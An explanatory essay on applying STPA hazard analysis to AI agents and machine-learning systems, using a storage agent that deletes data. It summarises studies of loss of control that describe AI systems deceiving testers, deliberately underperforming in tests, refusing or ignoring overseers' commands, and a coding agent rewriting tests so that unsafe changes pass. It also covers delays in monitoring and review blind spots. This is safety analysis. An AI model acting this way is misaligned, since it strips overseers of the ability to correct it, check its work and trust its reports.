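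$$(SC,\ T,\ CA,\ Co)$$

The source, $SC$, is the controller that can give the command. The type, $T$, is limited here to "provided" or "not provided". $CA$ is the control action, or command. The context, $Co$, is a set of conditions, each with a variable and a value. The combination counts as an unsafe control action only if it can cause one of the system's hazards.

To find the variables, Thomas breaks down the wording of the hazard. One of his examples is a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, where the hazard is that it irradiates a prohibited area of the patient. This gives two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit. The first depends on where the beam points and where the patient is, and the patient's position depends on the position of the table and how the patient is lying on it.

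H-1 is that the storage system cannot recover data that somebody needs. Its wording gives three yes/no variables: whether a running service needs the data, whether a user needs it, and whether a copy exists. The inventory would list the service but not the user. The three variables make $2^3 = 8$ contexts. The table assumes that any attached service needs its data.

| Running service attached? | Unlisted user depends on the data? | Recoverable copy exists? | Does deletion lead to H-1? |
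|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

Deletion is unsafe in three of the eight contexts. If $S$ stands for an attached service, $U$ for an unlisted user and $C$ for a recoverable copy, the whole table reduces to

$$\text{deletion leads to H-1} \iff (S \lor U) \land \neg C$$

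Deletion leads to H-1 if a service or an unlisted user needs the data and there is no recoverable copy. The finance team's case is the sixth row. In Thomas's notation, its source is the storage agent, its type is "provided", its command is "delete", and its context is that no service is attached, an unlisted user depends on the data and there is no recoverable copy.

In the table, "Recoverable copy exists" has to mean that somebody could restore the data, not just that the company has a backup system. Otherwise the analyst would be assuming that a safeguard works, which Leveson and Thomas warn against.

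The first row shows how analysts can discover a hazard they missed. Deleting a volume that a running service is using will probably interrupt the service even if a copy exists, because restoring the copy takes time. That would be a loss (L-2), but none of the three hazards describes it. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe command with no matching hazard may mean that a hazard is missing. The analysts should go back to step 1 and add one, for example that the storage system cannot supply data when a service needs it.

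The table also helps make vague timing precise. Thomas gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a vehicle "too early". An engineer can't do much with that, but can design a check for "while the vehicle's thrusters are on". Similarly, deleting a volume "before its backup has finished" means deleting it when no recoverable copy exists, which is one of the three unsafe rows if somebody needs the data.

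For the storage agent, the most useful part of Thomas's structure is a check on the design. He points out that a controller must at least be aware of the hazardous contexts to avoid giving unsafe commands in them, so its process model has to contain every variable in those contexts. The agent can check the inventory for attached services and the backup records for copies, but it has no variable for unlisted users, so it cannot distinguish the sixth row (unsafe) from the eighth (safe). The design therefore fails the check before the agent has deleted anything.

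### Listing combinations and finding conflicts

Once the analysts have chosen the variables, software can generate every combination. The delete command has 16, because the agent can give or withhold it in each of the eight contexts. People who know the system then strike out the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise in which the team doesn't need to add anything. He acknowledges that the method still relies on people to identify the variables, so any variable they leave out will be missing from every combination.

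Each new yes/no variable doubles the list, so ten variables would give 1,024 contexts and 2,048 combinations for a single command. Thomas suggests starting with a few broad variables and splitting them later, and he describes ways to simplify large tables.

The formal version can also detect conflicts. Let $HP$ be true when giving command $CA$ in context $Co$ causes hazard $H$, and let $HNP$ be true when withholding the command does. $R$ is true when the controller is required to give the command. A safe set of requirements then has to satisfy two rules:

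$$HP(H, SC, CA, Co) \Rightarrow \neg R(SC, CA, Co)$$

$$HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) \Rightarrow R(SC, CA, Co)$$

The controller must not give a command that would cause a hazard, and must give a command if withholding it would cause one. If both rules apply to the same command in the same context, no $R$ can satisfy them. For the storage agent, this could happen when storage is full and the finance team's volume is the only one large enough to make a difference. Deleting it leads to H-1, and keeping it leads to H-2. Software can find the conflict but usually can't resolve it. The company would have to change the design, perhaps by keeping some spare capacity.

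Thomas found conflicts of this kind in a case study of a nuclear power plant. The plant has a valve on the pipe that carries steam away from a steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor. If a tube inside the generator ruptures or one of its pipes leaks, closing the valve helps contain the problem but also removes a route for the heat. Thomas used four variables with two values each, which gave 16 contexts. In the seven with a rupture or leak and inadequate backup cooling, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous.

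After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these seven contexts. Existing controllers did not account for the state of the backup cooling and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. He provisionally suggested leaving the valve open if only a tube had ruptured and closing it if there was a leak in the pipes, and he asked for experts to review this carefully. People still had to make the difficult decisions that the table had identified.

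### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes the causal factors that can lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. Analysts ask why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

Many of the causes are the control flaws from Leveson's 2004 paper, such as a wrong process model or late feedback. Leveson and Thomas also list unsafe commands from another controller and correct feedback that the controller misinterprets or ignores. The design may also lack the necessary feedback.

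Here are three scenarios for the finance team's case, in which no service is attached, an unlisted user depends on the data and there is no recoverable copy.

Storage is nearly full, and the agent looks for volumes to delete. The inventory has a field for attached services but none for people or teams who read a volume occasionally. The finance team's volume has no attached service, so the agent treats it as unused and deletes it.

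The agent gets no feedback from the finance team. It posts a list of planned deletions in the platform team's chat channel and waits for a day, but nobody in the finance team follows that channel. When no objection arrives, the agent takes this as agreement and deletes the volume.

**Stale permission.** A year earlier, this part of the storage held only test data, and the platform team allowed the agent to delete anything in it. The finance team has since moved its records there. Nobody withdrew the permission, so the storage service accepts the agent's command and deletes the volume.

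In the last scenario, the agent acts on a permission that was reasonable when the platform team granted it. The team's failure to withdraw the permission is another unsafe control action, and analysts would look for its causes too. One might be that nobody tells the team when data move.

Each scenario is a short story because Leveson and Thomas consider it a mistake to list factors such as "missing field" or "old permission" on their own. A list makes it easy to overlook how factors combine. The missing field does no harm if the finance team reads the notice, and the notice matters less if the agent has no permission to delete the volume.

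A scenario also has to include the reason the feedback was inadequate. In the aircraft example, the brake computer does not brake after landing because it still represents the aircraft as airborne. Leveson and Thomas mark this scenario as unfinished until it includes the reason no touchdown signal arrived. The wheels might have been sliding on a wet runway instead of spinning fast enough, or a crosswind landing might have produced conflicting signals. Engineers need to know which of these happened before they can fix the problem.

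### Thomas's top-down procedure

Working backwards from an unsafe command to its causes can be hard for beginners, and it is not clear when they should stop. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes a newer procedure that starts with a few broad scenarios and adds detail only where necessary. Analysts go round the control loop and sort the scenarios into four classes according to where things go wrong. Each class has a template that they fill in.

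For a command that is unsafe when given, the templates and the storage example look like this.

| Where it goes wrong | Template | Storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Input correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the command | The agent receives a note that the finance team needs the volume, and deletes it anyway |
| Feedback | The context is true, but the input does not adequately show it | The finance team needs the volume, but nothing the agent receives shows this |
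| Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The agent does not order the deletion, but the storage service receives an order to delete |
| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The storage service receives no order, but the volume disappears |

The analysts then ask how each of these could happen, first when something is broken and then when everything works as specified. An agent might ignore a correct note because its instructions put a target for free space above everything else. An old script that uses the same account might send the storage service a deletion order. Or the storage service might automatically remove a volume because it has been unattached for 60 days.

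The automatic rule would destroy the finance team's records even if the agent were perfect. An analysis of only the agent's decisions would miss this. The three scenarios for the finance team's case don't cover it either, because they all involve the agent giving the command.

Wherever possible, Thomas looks for a broad solution before going into detail. If the company can ensure that every deleted volume remains recoverable for a year, it may not need to list all the ways a deletion order could go wrong. If no broad solution exists, the analysts refine the scenario. They often have to ask people who know the system, since an STPA specialist can't be expected to know which scripts share an account.

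Thomas lists 14 projects that used the new approach, in fields from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that in every one, analysts found scenarios that people had previously overlooked. He also reports less repetition and less dependence on who does the analysis. But the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and it's unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. These are the developer's own observations, from tutorial slides. People might well find something new when they analyze a system a second time, whichever procedure they use, so the reports don't show how much of the improvement came from the templates.

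### From scenarios to constraints

The analysts can now write constraints that are more specific than "the agent must not delete needed data":

- The inventory must record every team that depends on a volume, including teams that use it only occasionally [missing inventory field].
- Before a volume is deleted, every team that has read it in the past 13 months must confirm that it no longer needs the data. Silence does not count as confirmation [no feedback from the finance team].
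- Permission to delete must lapse when a part of the storage changes its owner or purpose, until the platform team renews it [stale permission].
- Automatic deletion rules must meet the same conditions as the agent's deletions [automatic rule].

Some of these constraints are stronger than others. The inventory constraint depends on teams keeping their entries up to date, and the finance team may not know that the inventory exists. Asking for confirmation works better, provided that the company chooses whom to ask from records of who has read each volume. If it asked only the users in the inventory, it would miss the finance team, whose data is at risk. The 13-month period is a guess that covers annual users with a month to spare. Where analysts don't yet have a number, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) and let the engineers fill it in later.

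Designers decide separately whether software or people should enforce each of the four constraints. Not all of the constraints require the agent to know about the finance team. The permission constraint, for example, could stop the deletion without any change to the agent's process model.

New constraints can create new problems, so the analysts check them too. Waiting for confirmation delays deletions, and storage may fill up in the meantime (H-2). The finance team can now refuse deletions, which makes it a controller. It might fail to object because the person who gets the requests has left the company, or it might refuse every request as a precaution. The analysts add the team's commands to the control structure and check each one for the four ways it could be unsafe.

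Thomas (2024) stresses in *STPA Introduction* that each result should remain traceable, from losses through hazards and unsafe control actions to scenarios and solutions. The labels in brackets record these links. If an engineer later wants to drop the confirmation step because it is slow, they can follow the labels from that constraint back to the scenario with the unread chat channel, then to the unsafe deletion, to H-1 and to the loss of business records. They can then see what the step was meant to prevent and ask the finance team whether it still needs the volume.

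## What has the method found in machine-learning and agent systems?

The storage example treated the agent as a box that receives information and gives commands. That is enough for most of an STPA. Without knowing how the agent makes decisions, analysts can list the losses, draw the arrows in and out of the box, and describe when a deletion would be unsafe. Step 4 is harder because analysts must explain why the agent would give the unsafe command.

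Analysts can read the code of ordinary software. The Mars Polar Lander's program had an entry for touchdown and a rule that stopped the engines when that entry changed to "landed". A neural network has no such readable rule. Its developers choose training data and a measure of success, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well. Nobody specifies what it should do in each situation. Instructions in plain language help, but they don't settle how a model will interpret them in a case nobody thought of. Any process model the network has is spread across the same numbers, so analysts can't simply read it.

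The behavior of a machine-learning component can also change after the analysis. A network may behave differently once its inputs stop resembling its training data, and a company can replace one model with another overnight without changing any label in the control structure.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI may be both a controller and a controlled process, as the storage agent is. Two process models can then be wrong. The agent's model of the storage leaves out the finance team, and in its model of the agent, the platform team may wrongly assume that the agent would have noticed the finance team.

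### Sepsis alarms, insulin and storyboards

In *From Silos to Systems*, an early adaptation of STPA to machine learning, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three quite different systems to see which parts of the method would need changing.

| System | Learned part | Who acts on the output | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm for premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression | A clinician | Death or injury of a baby, the doctor's credibility |
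| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas (Canada) | Reinforcement learning | The pump, with nobody in between | Death or injury of the patient, comfort and autonomy |
| Image generation for video storyboards | Text-to-image models | An artist | Creativity, diversity, reputation |

Each system was analyzed using three boundaries, drawn around activities such as preparing the data, building the model and using the result, which produced nine control diagrams in total. Many of the controllers in these diagrams are teams of people, because decisions about data and testing are also commands that can be unsafe.

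The alarm in the sepsis project is supposed to warn of an infection before a doctor suspects one. In one of the project's unsafe commands, the team that prepares the data could choose clinical variables that already contain information about doctors' suspicions, such as a test that doctors order only when they are worried. A model trained on these would look accurate on past records, because its predictions would partly reflect those suspicions, but it would give little early warning on a real ward. The model is a linear regression, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read, but someone who didn't know why doctors order the test still wouldn't see the problem from the weights.

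The alarm's position in the control structure depends on whether the hospital requires doctors to act on it. If it does, the alarm constrains the doctors and belongs above them in the diagram. Otherwise, the alarm is feedback to them. The software is identical in both cases, so testing the model alone can't show which one applies.

Many of the causes identified in step 4 were organisational. Model developers often use datasets that another group collected for its own reasons, and they have no channel for reporting problems back to that group. In the storyboard case, an analyst responsible for ethics and safety passes requirements to product managers, who pass them to data scientists, but the analyst gets no feedback on whether the dataset meets them. Other causes involved the user. For example, a doctor who does not understand why the alarm sounded might order the wrong test.

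Rismani and colleagues concluded that the four steps carry over to machine learning with a few adaptations, and they turned these into a guideline called PHASE. Engineers usually agree that a crash is a loss, but people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator. Analysts following PHASE therefore look for losses in published lists of algorithmic harms and in regulations, and consult the people affected. The guideline also includes suggested boundaries for AI projects.

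The boundary around the model itself was harder to draw. Leveson and Thomas's rule is to include in the system the parts that designers have some control over. Developers control a network's architecture and training data, but they don't directly control what it learns and sometimes don't understand it. So what the network learns is physically inside the system but partly outside the designers' control, a case the rule does not anticipate.

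Some entries are weaker than the sepsis example. One hazard is that the system produces a model that does not meet performance requirements such as accuracy, but much of the purpose of a hazard analysis is to work out what those requirements should be. The depth of the research also varied, from one preliminary meeting and a published article for the sepsis alarm to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the storyboards. The paper does not report whether any of the projects changed its design as a result. None of the three systems was an agent in the current sense. The paper also describes arrows for control and feedback as a poor way to represent people who make decisions together.

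### Language models and a delivery drone

At about the same time, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applied the method to a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. The system would search the orders for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which would write the answer. The loss to prevent was a planning decision based on false information.

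Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions. In one, the search fails to supply relevant records that exist. The language model could then correctly summarise everything it received and still give a wrong answer, with no sign in its input that a passage was missing. In another, the human user does not check the system's output. Schulker then compared the list with the available tests for language models and found that some tests were irrelevant to the losses, and that the literature offered no help in measuring certain security risks, such as unauthorised access. This result is modest but useful, because it shows developers which of their test scores do not measure the harm they are worried about.

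Schulker could divide the system into parts, such as the search and the language model. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that analysts can't divide this way. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control, and engineers can check each one. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single network that turns sensor readings directly into movements. Analysts can't isolate the decision behind any one command, and examining every combination of situation and movement would take far too long.

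They divided the mission into phases instead of dividing the network. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps on the entire task of flying through a forest and delivering a package, then tested the same network separately on three phases (takeoff and open flight, avoiding obstacles, and landing). The requirements included staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Their procedure varies conditions such as sensor noise, response delays, fog, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour, and records when the drone gets into trouble, rather than reasoning about causes. Developers can use the results to limit the conditions in which the drone may fly, or to retrain it with more practice in the conditions it handles badly.

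This resembles Thomas's table of contexts, except that a simulation replaces the expert who marks each row as safe or unsafe. It has the same weakness, because testing cannot show the effect of a variable that nobody thought to include or that the simulator does not model. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the approach cannot give formal guarantees, and that the tests reveal correlations between conditions and unsafe behaviour, not why the network behaves that way. They also had to give up part of what makes STPA useful, because a map of mission phases leaves out the people and organisations that send the drone out.

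Researchers have also applied STPA to more general AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to frontier AI and argues that the resulting loss scenarios could inform risk assessments better than an unstructured analysis could. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to an agent that manages a calendar.

### When the overseers are wrong about the AI

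Barrett and colleagues catalogued the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They started with a simple loop in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI, then examined each part of the loop in turn.

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| Control algorithm: how the overseers decide what to do | They know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much |
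| Process model: what the overseers take to be true of the AI | They think the AI is less capable than it is |
| Controlled process: the system containing the AI | The AI ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended and ignores some commands |
| Actuators and sensors: how commands and feedback travel | The AI treats a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

In one scenario the AI isn't at fault. It understands the system's purpose better than its overseers do, recognises that their command would create a hazard, and refuses. The scenario still belongs in the catalogue because overseers have less control when they can't rely on the AI to follow their commands, even if the refusal prevents an accident.

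The process-model causes are the most relevant to unrepresented effects. Barrett and colleagues give six, and most are easier to understand using the storage agent as an example.

- **Wrong reward.** The overseers think that training rewarded one thing when it rewarded something slightly different, and their tests don't distinguish the two. Suppose they want the agent to delete only data that nobody needs, but training rewarded deletions that nobody complained about. In tests, people who lose data complain at once. The finance team would not complain until its next audit.
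- **Wrong lesson from the right reward.** The AI learns a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in tests. If the unneeded volumes in training were always the oldest, the agent might learn to delete old volumes.
- **Deception.** The AI recognises when people are testing it, behaves well, and pursues another goal when they are unlikely to notice.
- **Underestimated capability.** The overseers design safeguards for a weaker system. The AI may have gained abilities that nobody expected, or it may have deliberately done badly in tests.
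- **Overestimated capability.** The overseers give the AI work it can't do reliably.
- **Changed conditions.** The surroundings stop resembling the training data and the AI copes badly, but monitoring does not pick this up and the overseers carry on as before.

The causes can all arise with a completely honest AI, except for deception and one version of underestimated capability, which require the AI to hide something. The finance team's loss fits best under overestimated capability, if the platform team assumed that the agent would find out who used a volume before deleting it.

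But this puts the mistake in the platform team's model of the agent, and the catalogue includes little about the agent's own model of the storage. Barrett and colleagues' definition of a process model would allow for an AI controller, but they limit the analysis to human ones. The loop between the agent and the storage service falls inside the box marked "controlled process", so the diagram doesn't show it. An analyst would have to draw that loop to find effects missing from the agent's model.

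The worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags plans for a bombing. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. In one scenario, the overseers add a term to the agent's instructions so that it will catch a phrase it had missed. They expect this to affect only messages with that phrase, but the agent changes how it judges all messages and becomes less accurate overall. Their process model of the agent is wrong about how far a change will spread. They might not find out soon, because comparing flags with other sources reveals a missed threat only if somebody else detected it.

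The paper reports that the catalogue was straightforward to apply and that many of its rows fitted the case, which suggests that it is usable. This result can't show whether the listed causes are the important ones, because the same team wrote the catalogue and invented the example. The paper calls the list preliminary and does not compare it with other frameworks.

The paper limits its analysis to an AI in operation, leaving out design and training. It does not fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine a human and an AI. Companies already use agents in several of these ways. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work for an AI much more capable than people.

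They also describe how control can decay without any single failure. Overseers become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and their understanding of the system becomes outdated as it changes. Several weaknesses can build up before an event exposes them all at once.

### A coding agent and the company around it

One member of that team, Sean Fillingham, also took part in a more detailed study of an agent at work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own coding agent internally. They based the company on public documents, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws that apply to such developers. They assumed it already had reasonable safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring, human code review and limits on what the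 agent can run.

They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. A developer could lose control in this sense even if the agent never resisted anyone.

One of the study's three methods was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers apply to an early description of how a future system should operate. AI developers don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. For every command in the description, they recorded who gives it, what it controls and what feedback comes back. Where the sources lacked this information, they wrote "absent" rather than guess. The resulting control structure had 21 rows and was incomplete or inconsistent at about 50 points.

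The public record was fairly detailed about the monitoring and restriction of agents but thinner on who is in charge of these measures. Four tasks had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might expect to find out who is responsible for them. The documents describe how access control, the list of permitted commands, automated security tests and restricted environments work, but not who writes the rules they enforce. If nobody is responsible for those rules, each exception can look reasonable while nobody tracks their combined effect.

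They also report that a named officer can expand a model's use, by allowing it inside the company before a full audit, while nobody has the matching power to cut it back. But their own table gives the same officer authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. No named person, however, seems to have the power to pause a model already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues say that a company may have internal owners who don't appear in its public documents. They found that outsiders can't tell, so they designed a second stage of the analysis to check each requirement against research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and to mark it as met, violated or unknown.

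### Valid commands that arrive too late

The STPA reduces the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The engineer and the safety team give commands to the agent, and the agent writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase. The analysis lists six losses, from stolen trade secrets to loss of human control over the codebase, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent's output enters the codebase without effective independent checking. Another is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.

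The unsafe control action discussed in most detail is a late order from the safety team to shut the agent down. The order is correct and the agent obeys it, but by then the agent has already produced something harmful. The two main reasons given for such a delay are that the team may recognise the problem but need approval before acting, or that the warning may be waiting in a queue.

In the public sources, monitoring usually starts after an agent has finished a session. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the session ends. If an agent made a harmful change at the start of a two-hour session, the change would be about two and a half hours old when someone first saw the warning. Other software might have started using it by then, and shutting down the agent would not remove it.

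A test that checks only whether the agent obeys a shutdown order would miss this problem, because the agent does obey. Designers can work on the problem without understanding the network's internals, by measuring the delays and comparing them with how quickly a change spreads.

A language model helped produce the list of scenarios. It generated about 250, which the researchers checked, and a second copy grouped them into 35 general types. One type describes code that is safe on its own but creates a weakness when combined with what is already in the system. This is probably the clearest unrepresented effect on the list, since an agent that sees only its own part of the code could not predict it. But the table traces it to the unsafe action of not writing code when asked, when the neighbouring entry, writing code with security flaws, would make much more sense. The shutdown order has a similar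 problem, because the researchers link it to a mismatch between safeguards and the agent's abilities but not to their hazard about speed.

These slips matter because an engineer who followed the links to find out what a safeguard was for would end up in the wrong place. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the wider problem by applying STPA to software that uses language models for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report sent out with unresolved errors.

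### How a blind spot gets through code review

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), starts from ordinary work. People and machines rarely do a task exactly the same way twice, and most of the differences are harmless. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, note how each function's output affects the others, and look for ways acceptable variations could combine into a serious problem.

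Carlucci and colleagues used six functions in their analysis. A developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious activity. The other two supply computing equipment and set policies for everyone else. The researchers found four patterns.

Two of the patterns concern safeguards that no longer fit the system. In "correlated control drift", the company gradually grants more exceptions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review rules as the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but the safeguards weaken together because they are all under the same pressure. In "model swap discontinuity", the company switches to a new model but leaves its monitoring adjusted to the old one.

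The other two patterns show how an agent's blind spot can spread to the people and tests meant to catch it. In an invented example, an engineer asks the agent to speed up a function that looks up customer records and checks whether the caller has permission. The agent sees that every program in the codebase that uses the function has already made the same check, so it deletes the function's check and explains in good faith that it was redundant. But a reporting tool that the agent cannot see also uses the function and relied on the deleted check.

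In "rationale-anchored review", the reviewer receives the code and the agent's explanation together. The reviewer reads that the deleted permission check was redundant, confirms that the programs the agent mentioned do check permission, and approves the change. Everything the reviewer verified was true, but the reviewer looked only at the programs named in the explanation, so the reviewer's process model has the same gap as the agent's. Somebody who saw only the deleted line might have asked what else uses the function. Carlucci and colleagues stress that haste isn't the cause, because an explanation also influences careful reviewers.

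"Codebase saturation" takes months. The agent writes code, the company accepts it, and the agent reads it as background for its next task. The agent also writes tests and documentation. In the invented case, an old test checked that the function refused callers without permission, and the agent rewrites it to match the new behaviour. Later agents see functions without permission checks and treat them as normal. They remove similar checks elsewhere, the tests pass, and the new code looks like the rest of the codebase. If an engineer puts the first check back, the rewritten test fails, which makes the repair look like a bug.

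Both patterns make the checks less independent. As with the two pumps, a second check helps much less if it tends to fail when the first does. If the agent wrote the test and the explanation from the same incomplete understanding, both may miss the error nearly every time. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one language model to review another's code, because the two models may share weaknesses.

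The argument is plausible, but reviewers might not do better without explanations, because an explanation can also expose a mistake, for instance when the code does something the agent did not mention. To find out which effect is larger, a company could give reviewers the same faulty changes with and without the agent's explanation. Carlucci and colleagues have no such measurements.

### What public documents can't settle

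FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, usually by watching them. Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go, so they derived their patterns from how the functions depend on one another, not from observation. They say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice. They also did not rank them, because estimates of likelihood and severity based on public documents would look more precise than they were.

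FRAM makes two assumptions that fit agents badly. The first is that technology is predictable compared with people, which the researchers had to set aside because the agent's output varies as much as a person's. The second is that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions. All four patterns can occur without bad intentions, but the method would be poorly suited to analyzing an agent that was deliberately working around its overseers.

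The researchers' choices also limit the analysis. They kept the models simple, covered only some of the possible unsafe actions, and acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. All six losses are the developer's own, so the analysis covers harm to the public only indirectly. They discarded two further FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

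They conclude that testing the model alone would have produced none of their findings. This is almost true by definition, since a test of a model can't show who is allowed to pause it or how long a warning waits in a queue. It is harder to know whether experienced engineers at these companies would find anything new in the list. The companies could check this against their incident histories and review records. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest measurements that would show whether safeguards are weakening.

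## How strong is the evidence that the method finds hazards others miss?

The obvious reason for a company with good engineers to spend weeks on an STPA would be that it finds hazards those engineers, or the methods they already use, would have missed.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas refer to many comparisons between STPA and older methods, including fault tree analysis, HAZOP and a version of FMEA. In every one, they write, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which nothing failed. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

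This is a strong claim from two people who developed the method, and the handbook gives readers little to check it with. It includes no counts and does not identify the comparisons, though a footnote points to talks at MIT's own workshops on the method. Leveson and Thomas explain that they left out references because they were writing a practical guide, which is reasonable for a manual.

The claim that STPA "found all" the scenarios FMEA found is much harder to satisfy than the claim that it found "many more", because a single scenario that an FMEA team found and the STPA team missed would disprove it. Finding "many more" partly follows from the definitions, because analysts who use FMEA as intended won't list an accident in which every component worked. Counting such accidents against FMEA shows that STPA covers more kinds of accidents, but not that people using STPA are good at finding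 them.

The best test uses accidents that the analysts didn't know about, because the right answer was fixed in advance and nobody could adjust the analysis to fit it. Even then, it matters how many accidents the organisers tried and how long each team's list of scenarios was, since a list of 500 is more likely to contain the right one than a list of 50.

A fair comparison would have several teams for each method, because with only one team per method, a better result might be due to better engineers. All the teams would have the same documents and the same number of hours, and the people judging the scenarios would not know which method had produced them.

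### Comparisons in nuclear power and aviation

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored a comparison of five methods for analysing digital control systems in nuclear plants, including FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA. One conclusion was that no single method, in its current form, could deal with all the hazards of these systems. EPRI's reports suggested combining two established methods instead of inventing a new one, and engineers later combined STPA with fault tree analysis in a procedure called HAZCADS.

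EPRI's conclusion does not necessarily contradict Leveson and Thomas. A method could find every scenario that the others find and still not be enough. For example, STPA does not estimate probabilities, and a plant operator with 200 scenarios has to decide which to deal with first. But the conclusion fits poorly with the impression the handbook gives that an organisation could replace its older methods with STPA and lose nothing.

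US regulators have shown interest in the method, but that interest is not independent evidence for it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, assessed the method, but Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. A document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists ways that STPA could simplify the agency's guidance for reviewing digital control systems. Simpler guidance would be useful to a regulator, but it is a different benefit from finding more hazards.

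The involvement of STPA's developers isn't reason enough to dismiss a comparison. They know how to use the method properly, and a test with badly trained analysts would be unfair to it. But they usually also decide what counts as a separate scenario and whether two scenarios match, which could bias the results.

### Google's pilot

In 2021, Tim Falzone of Google and Thomas reported on a pilot study of STPA at Google, which wanted to prevent outages in its services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

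This is better evidence than a list of plausible scenarios, because the defects were in real systems at a company that takes reliability seriously. But the judgement about the four incidents came after they had happened. Once we know that an outage began with a wrong measurement, an entry such as "the controller receives a measurement that is too low" looks like a prediction, though before the outage it may have been one entry among hundreds.

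To prevent an incident, the engineers would have had to write down the right scenario, take it seriously, fix the problem in time and choose a fix that worked. Suppose each step had an 80% chance of success, given success in the earlier ones. The chance of all four would be $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, so an analysis that "would have prevented" four incidents would on average have prevented about 1.6. The 80% is invented, but any judgement made in hindsight needs some discount of this kind.

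To judge the four incidents as evidence, we also need to know how many major incidents the analysis would not have prevented, and what the same two engineers would have found in five months with another method, or by reading the code and asking colleagues what worried them.

*The demon of the gaps*, a blog post about software reliability, criticises this way of counting more generally. Companies often ask what share of past incidents a new technology would have prevented, and if the answer is 20%, they expect availability to improve by about 20%. The post suggests treating reliability work as improving the odds that a system stays up longer, without assuming a fixed effect. On this view, the pilot is evidence that STPA can find defects that matter, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many incidents the next analysis will prevent.

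### What Google reported later

Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss give more detail about one incident in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, a computing association. A Google program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program reduces the quota. An STPA quickly identifies the relevant unsafe control action, in which the program cuts a quota below what the service needs.

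Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that engineers had given a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas, but less to the complicated calculation of how much each service was using. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota from it. The program held the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received a message about it. The cut went ahead and caused a major outage.

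The program worked as its designers intended, given the number it had. It waited for an objection from people who did not know there was anything to object to, like the storage agent that posts its planned deletions where the finance team won't see them. The article doesn't make clear whether anyone had analysed the program before the outage, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

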